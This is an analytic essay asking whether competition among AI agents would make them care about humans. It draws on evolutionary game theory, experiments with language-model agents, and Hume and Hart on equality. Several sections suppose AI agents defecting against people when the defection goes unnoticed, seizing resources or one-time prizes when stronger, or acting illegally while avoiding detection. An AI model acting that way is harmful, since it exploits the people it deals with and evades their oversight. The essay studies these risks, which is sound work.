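# Would competition among AI agents produce concern for humans?

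## The argument that competition would make AI agents moral

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler conjectured that machines would one day surpass people but treat them kindly, because the machines would need people to build, feed and repair them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now hold a similar hope for a different reason. They point out that evolution is a competition, and that it made humans cooperative and gave them moral feelings. They reason that AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, will compete too, so they should also turn out moral, and humans should be better off for it.

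Butler wrote four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and he treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He thought machines were selected for their usefulness to people, much as animals and plants are shaped by natural selection. In time, humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He found some comfort in this because people generally treat their livestock well, and machines would depend on people as people depend on livestock. He even suggested that meat-eating had added to the animals' happiness. He may have been joking, but the suggestion shows that "kindly" treatment can include feeding and doctoring a flock that the farmer intends to slaughter.

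He expected the dependence to last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and he thought people would help them get there, since nothing would please us more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". He did not trust his own conjecture, and he closed the letter with a call to destroy every machine immediately. Butler returned to the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, where he attributed the hope of kind treatment to other people and called the future they accepted dishonourable.

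Butler's reason for hope was that machines need people. The modern argument starts somewhere else, with competition among the machines themselves.

### The steps and who defends them

1. Evolution by natural selection is competitive: variants that spread faster displace variants that spread more slowly.
2. In humans this competition nevertheless produced cooperation, and with it moral feelings such as affection, guilt and anger at cheats.
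3. AI agents will compete with one another, and selection will act on them.
4. So AI agents will become cooperative and moral as well.
5. So humans will benefit.

Defenders of the argument state it less bluntly, and each relies on a different step. They can draw on serious research for the claim about humans. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory of morality-as-cooperation in 60 societies. On this theory, morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in human social life. These solutions include helping kin, helping one's group and returning favours. Luís Moniz Pereira, in *Machine Ethics*, looks to human moral evolution for lessons about machines. He argues that the more creatures depend on cooperation, the more they benefit from being good at it, and so from investing in shared morals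 that attract partners.

*Morality as Cooperation Part II*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, extends the theory to intelligent agents in general. If cooperation brings tangible benefits, such agents "will be forced to derive a protocol for cooperating", and that protocol would be their moral code. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the bolder claim that complex adaptive systems converge on cooperation and that defection is the pathological exception.

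J. Storrs Hall gave an early full version of the argument in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a 2007 book chapter. He pointed to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs prospered by cooperating with other cooperative programs. Hall argued that AIs living in an environment like ours would eventually evolve a similar morality, and that if people built that morality in at the start, it should be stable. The second claim is more modest, because competition would only have to preserve the morality, not produce it. Hall also warned that AIs may differ in ability far more than humans do, which could cancel the evolutionary pressure to return favours.

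Hall is also one of the few to argue for the last step, that humans in particular would gain. He relies on the economic law of comparative advantage. Suppose a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while Joe can make one of either. If they swap twelve of the worker's widgets for eight of Joe's doohickeys, the skilled worker saves half an hour and Joe saves four hours, compared with making those goods themselves. Hall concludes that AIs will find it worth trading with us however productive they become. The example assumes that the skilled worker trades with Joe rather than taking his workshop.

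The fullest recent statement of this argument is *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026), the text of a talk Beren Millidge gave in December 2025. He argues that competition creates cooperation because a group that works together overpowers individuals who fight each other. On his account, human values mostly serve to sustain such groups. Affection and friendship secure help in times of trouble, anger and envy drive people to punish cheats, and ideas such as honour and justice let a whole society teach and enforce the same habits. Little of this looks specific to humans, so he thinks a society of AIs might well develop similar values. AIs might even cooperate better, since they could exchange mental states directly, remember a betrayal for much longer and inspect one another's code.

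Beren's argument, however, depends largely on its conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, memory and reputation, and a reasonable means of communication. He grants that if two agents meet only once, each should defect, or refuse to cooperate. The agents must also have limited computing power. People follow a rule such as "do not steal" because they cannot work out on every occasion whether stealing would benefit them. An agent that could work this out might still cooperate, but Beren doubts that it would have values in any sense a moral philosopher would recognise.

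All of these conditions concern how AIs relate to one another. In the talk, Beren describes humans as onlookers to an exchange too fast for them to join, and he suggests connecting human brains to computers so that they can take part. He acknowledges that he has no good answer for a world of many AIs. The claim that moral AIs would make humans better off therefore gets little support even from its ablest defender.

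The argument from competition is separate from the claim that greater intelligence makes agents more ethical. The economist Scott Sumner sees such a pattern, and *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* is a reply to him. If Sumner is right, a highly intelligent AI would become ethical even without rivals. The argument from competition does not imply this, and Beren regards a lone dominant AI as the case in which his own reasoning fails.

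### How selection can act on software

Natural selection can act on things without genes if they meet three conditions identified by the biologist Richard Lewontin. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems can meet all three.

- *Variation.* Individuals differ. AI agents can differ in their goals, their picture of the world and their skill at planning, and customers who want different things will pay for different agents.
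- *Retention.* Later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers can copy a system outright, adapt an old model into a new one, or reuse its design and training data. An agent that imitates another agent's behaviour also passes something on.
- *Differential fitness.* Some variants spread faster than others. Fitness here means just that rate of spread, and for an AI agent it comes down to how much others copy, imitate, fund or deploy it.

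Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, uses web browsers to illustrate how designs can spread or die out without reproducing biologically. Internet Explorer had Microsoft's backing, but users left it because it grew slow and incompatible with many sites. Google's Chrome spread, and Microsoft later built its own Edge browser on Chrome's underlying technology. A system's fitness depends on what gets it adopted, which need not be what makes it good. An agent can spread if it merely appears useful or if its owner finds it awkward to switch off.

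The mathematics contains no biology either. When successors inherit a trait exactly, the Price equation, which describes how traits change in frequency, reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the value of the trait, w is the fitness of the variant that carries it, and w̄ is the average fitness. The left-hand side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Suppose there are a hundred agents, half of which help people to their own disadvantage. If each helper leaves one successor and each non-helper leaves 1.2, the next generation contains 50 helpers among 110 agents, so their share drops from 50 to about 45 per cent. The good that the helpers did would affect this result only if it changed how many successors they left.

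Two kinds of selection could decide that number. In breeder selection, people choose which AI systems to copy and keep, much as Butler saw them do with watches and clocks. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine*, however, that selection becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it. In ecosystem selection, AI systems spread through their own success at gaining resources, without anyone choosing them.

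### Why helping needs a return

Cooperation here means accepting a loss c so that another party gains a benefit b, whatever the motive. In the simplest model, the donation game, two agents meet and each decides whether to help the other, with b larger than c. The table shows the payoff to one of them.

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | b − c | −c |
| Agent does not help | b | 0 |

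Suppose b is 3 and c is 1. If both agents help, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets nothing. If its partner helps, an agent gets 2 by helping and 3 by refusing. If its partner refuses, it loses 1 by helping and nothing by refusing. Refusing is better by c in both cases. When the two meet only once and neither will learn who the other was, no later consequence can make helping the better choice, so two self-interested agents both refuse, even though each would do better if both helped.

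Now suppose a whole population of agents meets at random, and a fraction x of them always help. A helper earns xb − c on average and a non-helper earns xb, so helpers again earn c less, however common they are and however large b is. If payoffs determine which agents spread, the helpers dwindle, even though a population of only helpers would do better than the one that replaces it.

So the first two steps of the argument conflict, and competition alone cannot have made humans cooperative. For cooperation to evolve, part of the benefit of helping has to return to the helper or to others that carry the same traits. Biologists have found several ways this happens, including repeated dealings with the same partner, reputation, kinship and competition between groups. The argument about AI agents depends on whether at least one of these would operate for them too.

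The same calculation shows a gap in Butler's conjecture. Lo and Zhao (2026), who open *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* with his sentence about kind machines, ask whether dependence on people would favour AI systems that help people. They compare lineages, which are groups of AI instances that share inherited traits, such as a model family and its successors. If ten lineages all run on human-built hardware and one spends resources on making humans healthier and richer, the grateful, prosperous humans may build more data centres, which all ten share equally. The helpful lineage has spent c and its nine rivals have spent nothing, so it falls behind even though all ten depend completely on people. Lo and Zhao conclude that dependence can favour helpful behaviour only if humans direct their support towards the lineages that helped.

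### Three outcomes under one word

"Moral AI" can mean three things, and its meaning shifts from one to the next during the argument. AI agents might cooperate with each other, cooperate with humans, or have concern for humans. Concern is a disposition to give weight to human welfare for its own sake, and it persists when helping humans no longer benefits the agent.

Evolutionary precedent best supports cooperation among AIs, because humans evolved to cooperate with each other. That cooperation would not by itself produce concern for humans. People trade, keep promises and nurse each other through illness, but they also run slaughterhouses. In the discussion of *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the LessWrong version of Beren's talk, one commenter asks whether competition has produced goodness only among humans of similar power, and finds the treatment of other species "not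 encouraging". Cooperation among AIs could even make things worse for anyone outside it. Another commenter compares meeting well-coordinated AIs to the experience of a wild animal that strays into a town, where all the separate people seem to act as a single organism.

Even if AI agents cooperated with each other, they would also have to find humans worth having as partners before they cooperated with them. That cooperation may still be only a business arrangement, without concern for humans. A third commenter observes that companies keep agreements and guard their reputations, but a world that contained only companies would still be dead.

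Concern differs from cooperation in that it continues when the return stops. One participant in the same discussion had used a certain kind of appointment calendar for five years, then heard of a better one and switched. An agent that cooperates because cooperation is useful would treat its partners the same way. If circumstances changed, it would drop them without any change in its character, whereas a friend would not. An observer may be unable to tell the two apart while helping brings benefits, so years of good behaviour from an AI agent that benefits from it are weak evidence of concern. The difference matters most when humans have least to offer, because they would then be relying on concern alone.

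### The opposing argument

Hendrycks draws the opposite conclusion from the same biology. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because rival companies and states will relax their safety measures and hand decisions to whichever systems perform best. Natural selection also tends to produce selfish behaviour except in special circumstances, which he does not expect in AI development. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Careful developers may build altruistic agents, but he expects others to build less scrupulous agents that outcompete the altruistic ones.

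In his example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal. It can come out ahead even if it rarely breaks the law.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that helps an agent to propagate, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. The lancet liver fluke, for example, is a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will swallow both, and it has no intentions. But an AI agent that serves its customers honestly, and spreads because they keep buying it, is also behaving in a way that helps it to propagate. Calling an agent selfish in this sense therefore does not show that it would treat humans badly, and Hendrycks and Beren are closer than their conclusions suggest.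 Hendrycks allows that AIs may come to return favours among themselves, though he expects humans to end up with little to offer. Beren does not hold that competition always produces good values. They differ over whether helping humans would go on raising an agent's fitness, and the fact that evolution is competitive does not answer that question.

Whether competition would make AI agents care about humans depends on what makes helping worthwhile. For each explanation of human cooperation, such as repeated dealings, reputation or kinship, we need to ask what the helper gains in return and whether humans can provide it to AI agents.

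## Repeated dealings between the same parties

The simplest way for a helper to get something back is to meet the same partner again. If Ann helps Bob today and Bob helps Ann next week, both end up better off, and each has a reason to continue. Biologists call it direct reciprocity when helping benefits the helper because the same partner will return the help later.

In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), Robert Trivers explained how natural selection could produce direct reciprocity. He had to show why selection would not always favor cheaters, who accept help and give none. A cheater gains by not helping, but if its partners respond by withdrawing their own help, it can lose far more than it gained, and selection then works against it. Trivers applied the model to human exchange, to the warning cries of birds and to cleaning symbioses, in which one animal eats the parasites off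 another. These two animals usually belong to different species, so the partners need not be related or alike. The differences between humans and AI agents therefore do not by themselves rule out direct reciprocity.

Axelrod and Hamilton, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), turned the idea into a repeated game in which the number of meetings isn't fixed in advance. After each meeting, the same two individuals meet again with probability w, which depends on such things as how long they live and how far they roam. Even a strategy as simple as tit for tat, which helps in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did last, can compete successfully in this game.

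### How likely another meeting has to be

Suppose two equal players repeat the donation game, in which a player who helps loses c and the partner gains b. Both follow a rule called grim trigger: each helps until the other refuses, then never helps again. The outside payoff, meaning what a party gets per round after cooperation ends, is zero here.

A player who keeps helping earns b − c in every round. The expected number of rounds, counting the present one, is 1 + w + w² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − w). A player who refuses now earns b once and nothing afterwards. Helping therefore pays when

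(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c ≥ b − wb, which simplifies to

w ≥ c/b

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives this ratio as the rule for direct reciprocity. With b = 5 and c = 1, the chance of another round has to be at least 0.2. At exactly 0.2 the players expect 1.25 rounds, so helping earns 4 × 1.25 = 5, the same as refusing. Helping earns about 4.4 at 0.1, which is worse than refusing, and 8 at 0.5, which is better. When help takes little from the giver and is worth a lot to the receiver, even a small chance of another round is enough.

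Meeting it does not guarantee cooperation, however. In a population where everybody refuses, a lone player who follows grim trigger pays c at the start of every partnership and gets nothing back. If a fraction p of the population follows grim trigger and the rest always refuse, grim trigger does better only when

p ≥ c(1 − w) / (w(b − c))

With b = 5 and c = 1, competition spreads reciprocators if they make up more than a quarter of the population when w is 0.5, or more than about 6 per cent when w is 0.8. If they make up less than that, competition drives them out.

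The derivation also relies on four assumptions:

- Each player recognises its partner, so that its response reaches the right party.
- Each player notices when the other has defected.
- Each player can respond, by withholding something the other wants.
- Neither player knows which round will be the last.

To see why the fourth assumption matters, suppose two players know that they will meet exactly ten times. In the tenth round, neither has any later help to lose, so both refuse to help. Both can foresee this, so they know that refusing in the ninth round won't change what happens in the tenth, and they refuse there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Axelrod and Hamilton concluded that when the number of meetings is known, always defecting is the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

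Mistakes also cause trouble. If two players each do the opposite of what they intended in one round out of ten, the first slip comes after about five rounds on average, and under grim trigger that slip ends their cooperation. Under a milder rule, a player responds to a defection by withholding help for one round and then resumes helping. Defecting against this rule gains c now and loses b − c in the next round, if there is one, so helping is at least as good as defecting when w ≥ c/(b − c). The milder rule lets cooperation recover from a mistake, and in the example it raises the threshold only from 0.2 to 0.25.

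### What language-model agents do when they meet again

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of sustaining cooperation among agents built from language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT. They used six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The agents played four games in every possible combination, and the researchers told each agent to maximise its own points.

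One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs equivalent to those of a donation game in which a player gives up 1 to give the partner 2. Another was a trust game between an investor and a business owner. In the traveler's dilemma, each of two sellers can gain by undercutting the other. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a common pool.

In the repeated version, the same agents kept meeting, saw what had happened in the last three rounds and faced a 0.8 chance of another round. For the prisoner's dilemma the threshold c/b is 0.5, so cooperation was well within reach. The alternatives worked as follows:

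- With *reputation*, agents changed partners every round but saw records of their new partners' past play.
- With a *mediator*, agents could hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knew beforehand. It might cooperate for all of them if all delegated, and defect for them otherwise.
- With *contracts*, agents agreed on payments to one another that depended on what each did.

The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated selection with replicator dynamics, where a model's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. The models started with equal shares, and the simulation ran for 1,000 steps. The percentages below show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, averaged over the four games.

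| Arrangement | Equal shares of the six agents | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| A single meeting | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with records of the partner's earlier partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The first two rows are good evidence for part of the argument from competition. Selection made an already uncooperative population slightly less cooperative when agents met once, but the same kind of selection led to almost full cooperation when they met repeatedly. It changed the mix of models without altering any of them. Models that handled repeated play badly became a smaller share of the population, and the survivors mostly met others that cooperated with them.

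Before selection, repetition alone did worse than contracts or mediators. Its results also varied widely by game. Agents achieved about 89 per cent of the possible gain in the trust game and 77 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, but only about a third in the other two games. Part of the reason may be that in a group of three, an agent that stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts the third member. Contracts make the choice easier because one well-designed proposal can make cooperation the best action for everybody. But somebody has to enforce a contract's payments, and players have to trust a mediator to follow its published plan. Repetition requires no enforcer or mediator, and after selection it did nearly as well.

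Reputation produced much less cooperation than repetition did, and extra information about earlier partners did not help. The agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with those that had no history.

Tewolde and colleagues also had another model classify the agents' written reasoning. Under each arrangement, the most common justifications were the agent's own payoff and the search for a stable strategy. Agents occasionally cited reciprocity in repeated play, and almost never cited conformity to social norms. This is unsurprising, since they were told to maximise points, but it shows how much agents can cooperate without any regard for their partners.

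When the researchers varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9, cooperation under repetition hardly changed. Every value they tried was above the threshold of 0.5, so this result does not show that the agents ignored the future. A chance of 0.3 would have been a better test, since cooperation should then collapse among agents that respond to incentives.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, give a reason to doubt that repeated dealings would always produce concern for humans. They had groups of six agents contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool missed its target, the players might lose all their savings, with a probability that the researchers varied. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, though they could only lose money by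 doing so. When a model was grouped with five scripted partners who never contributed, the target was out of reach, but no model cut its contributions to zero.

An agent with such a habit looks cooperative among copies of itself, but it is not reciprocating, because its help does not depend on what it gets back. Selection could gradually remove the habit or preserve it. In a simulated population of one group of six, selection by payoff favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 with random mixing, selection favoured the model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high.

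### Which strategies win when programs evolve

In the experiments described so far, the models chose their moves round by round. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) instead asked four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles, then turned them into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds.

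Zúñiga Bolívar then used their payoffs in a Moran process, a standard simulation of selection in a small population. Agents that earn more are more likely to be copied, and each copy replaces another agent, until only one type is left. The simulation used populations of twelve agents and ran 500 times for each condition.

When all three attitudes started with four agents each, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. In a later paper, he gives the count as nine. Aggressive agents took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, less than the 33 per cent expected by chance. A match lasted 1,000 rounds, so reciprocators could punish an early defection by withholding help for hundreds of rounds.

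Errors weakened this advantage. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping, aggressive agents won more often in all twelve combinations. When they also started with eight of the twelve places, they took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, though chance alone would give 67 per cent. In all four models, aggressive agents also came closer to matching the payoffs of cooperative agents after the model had criticised and rewritten its own strategies.

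These results are evidence about the strategies more than about the character of the models, because the models were prompted for aggression or cooperation. They also come from very small populations. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that the team whose method he adopted has since simulated hundreds of agents that learned from one another, and found that newer models made outcomes worse. Long matches clearly give cooperative programs an advantage, but it is still unknown whether that advantage holds in larger populations.

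### An agent that values its partner

Grim trigger and tit for tat attend only to what a partner does. The Bayesian Reciprocator, which Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues designed for *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), tries to infer what the partner values. Its utility is

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ

Rᵢ is the reciprocator's own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player j, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability the reciprocator assigns to j's having the same utility function as itself. This probability starts at 0.5, and the reciprocator updates it after every action it observes. In a donation game it helps when B × b exceeds c, which means B must be above c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, it helps as long as it thinks there is more than a 0.2 chance that its partner is also a reciprocator.

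Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a Moran process with ten players, each of which was a Bayesian Reciprocator, a selfish player or an unconditional altruist. Every decision had different costs and benefits. When pairs met only once or twice, selfish players prevailed. When they met about three times or more, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type. With nine meetings, it stayed ahead of the selfish type until the rate of mistaken actions approached 30 per cent, because it treats one bad action as weak evidence about a partner it trusts.

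An agent that counts its partner's payoff in its own utility also avoids the problem of the last round. Its reason to help does not depend on what it would lose later by refusing, so it applies in the final round as much as in the first. Of the models and experiments in this section, this one comes closest to showing that competition can favour an agent that gives weight to another's welfare.

However, the agent gives this weight only to players that it takes to be of its own type, which is why Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a parochial cooperator. It gives none to a selfish player, or to an unconditional altruist once it has worked out what the altruist is. It would therefore stop valuing people who treated it kindly whatever it did. It might keep valuing people who reciprocate as it does, since the designers intend the comparison of types to cover only how each party values others,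 not tastes in food or humour. Even then, it would care about them as reciprocators, and its concern would end if it stopped seeing them that way.

### When one of the players is a person

The populations in these experiments included no humans, so the results are not direct evidence of how selection would lead AI agents to treat people.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and ten rounds of a coordination game against GPT-4. Some played the ordinary model, and others played a version prompted to predict the person's next move before choosing its own. The prompt slightly raised joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but made no detectable difference to what people earned in that game. The experiment did not involve selection among agents, and GPT-4 is now several generations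 old.

GPT-4 also reciprocated poorly. When a scripted partner defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game, GPT-4 never cooperated again unless the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. It played no differently in the last round or when the odds of further rounds changed, whereas people often cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Its lack of response to the odds is more telling than its permanent defection, which is a defensible strategy in a game of ten known rounds.

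People may be worse partners for AI than they are for each other. In a large online experiment with two-player economic games, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people became less cooperative, less trusting and less trustworthy when ChatGPT took over their partner's decisions. Reciprocity depends on both sides returning help, so an AI agent that adapted to less cooperative partners would have less reason to help them.

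### Who the lasting player is

To see what repetition alone could do for humans, suppose a person and an AI agent have the same payoffs as the equal players above. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 5, and each gets nothing once cooperation ends. A large difference in power would change these payoffs, but w raises difficulties even if they stay the same.

With two people it is obvious who might meet again. With AI it is not. A person who uses an AI agent today and again next month may be dealing with a different instance (a separate run of the software), a newer model, or only the same company. Suppose the AI player lasts for an average time L, with a constant risk of disappearing, and the person returns after a time T. If the person is certain to return, then

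w = e^(−T/L)

Helping is worthwhile when T is at most L × ln(b/c), which is about 1.6 times L when b = 5 and c = 1. The lifetimes in this table are made up for illustration.

| Lasting player | Average life | w if the person returns daily | Longest gap at which helping pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | 1 hour | almost 0 | 1.6 hours |
| One model version | 1 year | 0.997 | 19 months |
| Model lineage | 5 years | 0.9995 | 8 years |
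| Company | 20 years | 0.9999 | 32 years |

Daily dealings between a person and an AI can count as a single meeting or a nearly endless relationship, depending on whether we treat the player as one instance or its whole lineage. An instance that runs for an hour and cares only about what happens in that hour has nothing to gain from the person's return the next day, but its lineage may have a great deal to gain. Since selection acts on traits that are copied, it could favour a lineage whose instances treat people well, even though no single instance runs long enough to benefit.

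For that to happen, people's responses have to affect the lineage as a whole. Someone who has had a bad experience with one instance must be able to recognise others from the same family and avoid them. Successors must also behave enough like their predecessors for past behaviour to be a guide. Zúñiga Bolívar's results suggest that this resemblance varies. With the plainest prompt and no errors, aggressive strategies took over in 4 per cent of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2 per cent for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figure fell further between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini, from 14 to 2 per cent. That was an improvement, but an equally large change for the worse would be just as possible, and a person who had learned to trust the old model would not expect it.

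A company may be a better candidate for the party that stays the same across dealings, because it has a name, a bank account and a legal duty to honour its contracts. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, repeated his earlier experiment with models from four Chinese companies and found clear differences among them. Aggressive strategies took over in 1 per cent of runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and in 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. He concludes that the laboratory determines how cooperative a model is. But he tested only one model from each company, and in his earlier study two Google models differed by more, at 2 and 14 per cent. A company that wants repeat business has a reason to consider its customers, but a person who is affected by an AI agent and pays nothing for it is not part of those repeated dealings.

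Replacing models matters less when people deal with them often. If someone uses a model daily and it lasts a year on average, the chance of another interaction is far above the threshold of 0.2. An announced retirement date is more of a problem, because it creates a known last round. If the agent knows the date, and its successor will inherit neither its gains nor its reputation with that user, the reasoning that unravels cooperation in the ten-round game applies. If the player is the whole line of models, the retirement date is only a change of version and the game continues.

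### Memory, speed and defections that nobody sees

CoopEval showed its agents the last three rounds, so they could reciprocate. An agent that begins each conversation with no record of earlier ones cannot withhold help from someone who cheated it the day before. The person does remember and can leave, which gives the lineage a reason to treat the person well, but the person has no such reason to treat the agent well. Stored memory would give the person one, and if a new model received the old one's records, the relationship could continue after the old model was replaced.

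An agent has more reason to cooperate with other AIs than with people, because AIs reply faster. Suppose an agent's run lasts an hour on average. Another AI that returns after a minute gives it a w of 0.98, while a person who takes two hours to reply gives it a w of about 0.14, which is below the threshold even though the payoffs are identical. People cannot reply much faster, but they could compensate by dealing with agents that run for longer.

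A defection also has to be noticed before anyone can answer it. Suppose a person spots each of an agent's defections with probability d and stops helping for good after spotting one. The agent gains c from every defection and risks losing all later cooperation only when the person catches it. The condition for helping becomes

w ≥ c / (c + d(b − c))

When d is 1, this is the familiar c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, a person who catches half of all defections needs w to be at least 0.33. That minimum rises to 0.71 for someone who catches a tenth, and to 0.96 for someone who catches a hundredth. For a daily user of a year-long model, w is still above 0.96, so frequent contact can make up for poor supervision, provided that the defections are eventually discovered and the person blames the right party.

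This works well enough for someone who asks an agent to write code every day and sees whether it runs, but badly for someone who asks for advice on buying a house once a decade. If the lineage lasts five years on average, the chance that it will still exist a decade later is about 0.14, so the agent would have no reason to help this buyer even if every defection were certain to be discovered.

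## When one party is much stronger

All the thresholds so far assume that both parties get nothing once cooperation ends. This assumption suits parties of equal strength. Ann keeps helping Bob because she values his help and would lose it if she stopped, and he helps her for the same reason. If Ann can manage without Bob, or can take what he used to give her, she loses little when he refuses to help. He can still follow tit for tat, but it no longer gives her a reason to treat him well.

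### What the stronger party gets by walking away

Suppose an AI agent and a person play the repeated game, and both follow grim trigger. Here c and b are the agent's own cost and benefit, and o is its outside payoff.

Helping still earns the agent (b − c)/(1 − w) in total, but refusing now earns it b once and then o in each later round, which adds wo/(1 − w). Helping therefore pays when

(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b + wo/(1 − w)

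Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and cancelling b leaves w(b − o) ≥ c. As long as b is larger than o, this means

w ≥ c/(b − o)

When o is zero, this is the familiar c/b. The table shows what happens to the threshold when c is 1.

| Value of the person's help (b) | Outside payoff (o) | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | no chance below 1 is enough |
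| 1.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 or less | 0 | no chance below 1 is enough |

When b is 5 and o is 4, the agent earns 4 a round whether or not it cooperates with the person. By refusing, it gains 1 immediately and loses nothing later, so more frequent contact can't make cooperation worthwhile. A daily user of a model that lasts a year has a w of 0.997, but even that supports cooperation only if o is at least slightly below 4. A higher o also requires better supervision. If the person catches a tenth of the agent's defections, w must be at least 0.91 when o is 3, compared with 0.71 when o is zero.

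Cooperation can fail here for two reasons. People may have less to offer, which lowers b. Or their help may be as valuable as ever, but the agent can replace it or take it by force, which raises o.

To see how different these are, suppose the agent can get the same benefit without the person's cooperation at a cost of m per round, where m is less than b. It might make the thing itself, buy it from another AI or seize it. Its outside payoff is then b − m, and the condition becomes

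w ≥ c/m

The agent's choice now depends on whether it loses less by dealing fairly with people than by the alternative, not on the value of their help. Someone who owns the land under a data centre supplies something extremely valuable, but his protection comes from the difficulty and expense of evicting him or moving the data centre. Making people more productive would raise b without raising m, and might even make them more attractive to rob.

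An agent can also seize a one-time prize S by defecting, on top of its other payoffs. The threshold then becomes (c + S)/(b + S − o). With b = 5, c = 1 and o = 0, a prize of 20 raises it from 0.2 to 0.84, and a prize of 100 raises it to 0.96. People would have to remain useful to the agent for a long time to be worth more to it than a large immediate prize.

The same condition applies to dealings among AI agents, where it is often easier to meet. Two agents with similar abilities and hardware can each make the other worse off for defecting. But an agent with a hundred times another's computing power may be able to do all of the other's work itself. The weaker agent is then in much the same position as a person, and reciprocity between the two fails.

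The terms get worse for the person before cooperation fails completely. Suppose o is 4, and the agent offers only half as much help, at half the cost to itself. Its threshold is now 0.5/(5 − 4), or 0.5, so cooperation can be worthwhile for it again. The person does the same work as before but gets 2.5 for it instead of 5. If o rises to 4.8, the agent will cooperate only if it gives less than a fifth of the original help. That is worth less than 1 to the person, whose own help costs 1, so no bargain remains that both would accept freely. A threat could still keep the person working. This might look like cooperation from outside, since the person keeps helping and the agent keeps leaving the person alone.

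### Hume, Hart and Gauthier on equality

David Hume described such an arrangement in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He held that the rules of justice and property exist only because they are useful. They would have no point if everybody had plenty of everything, and they give way when shipwreck survivors grab whatever might save them. He then imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they could not resist, however badly people provoked them. Hume thought we would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but that justice would not restrain us, so they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

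*Hume on Resentment*, an essay by the philosopher Annette Baier, points out that Hume uses social-sounding words such as command, obedience and tenure to describe the position of these creatures. Yet he denies that our dealings with them could count as society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

Hume separated justice from humanity, or compassion. Rules of justice make sense between parties who can hurt or help one another. Creatures with no bargaining power would have to rely on the stronger party's humanity, which would need some other source.

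Hume also gave an example in which humanity failed to restrain the stronger party. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America tempted them to treat those peoples as people treat animals, and to "throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The native peoples were not helpless like the creatures Hume had described, but it was enough that the Europeans imagined they were.

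In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart counted "approximate equality" among the plain facts that give law and morality much of their content. People differ in strength and intelligence, but nobody is powerful enough to subdue the others for long without help. This makes mutual restraint worthwhile. It also makes punishment possible, since the people who support the law can usually overpower those who break it. If some people were vastly stronger than others, Hart thought, the weak would have to submit "on the best terms they could make", and rival strongmen would each gather a group of dependants. The person who accepts half the help for the same work is accepting such terms.

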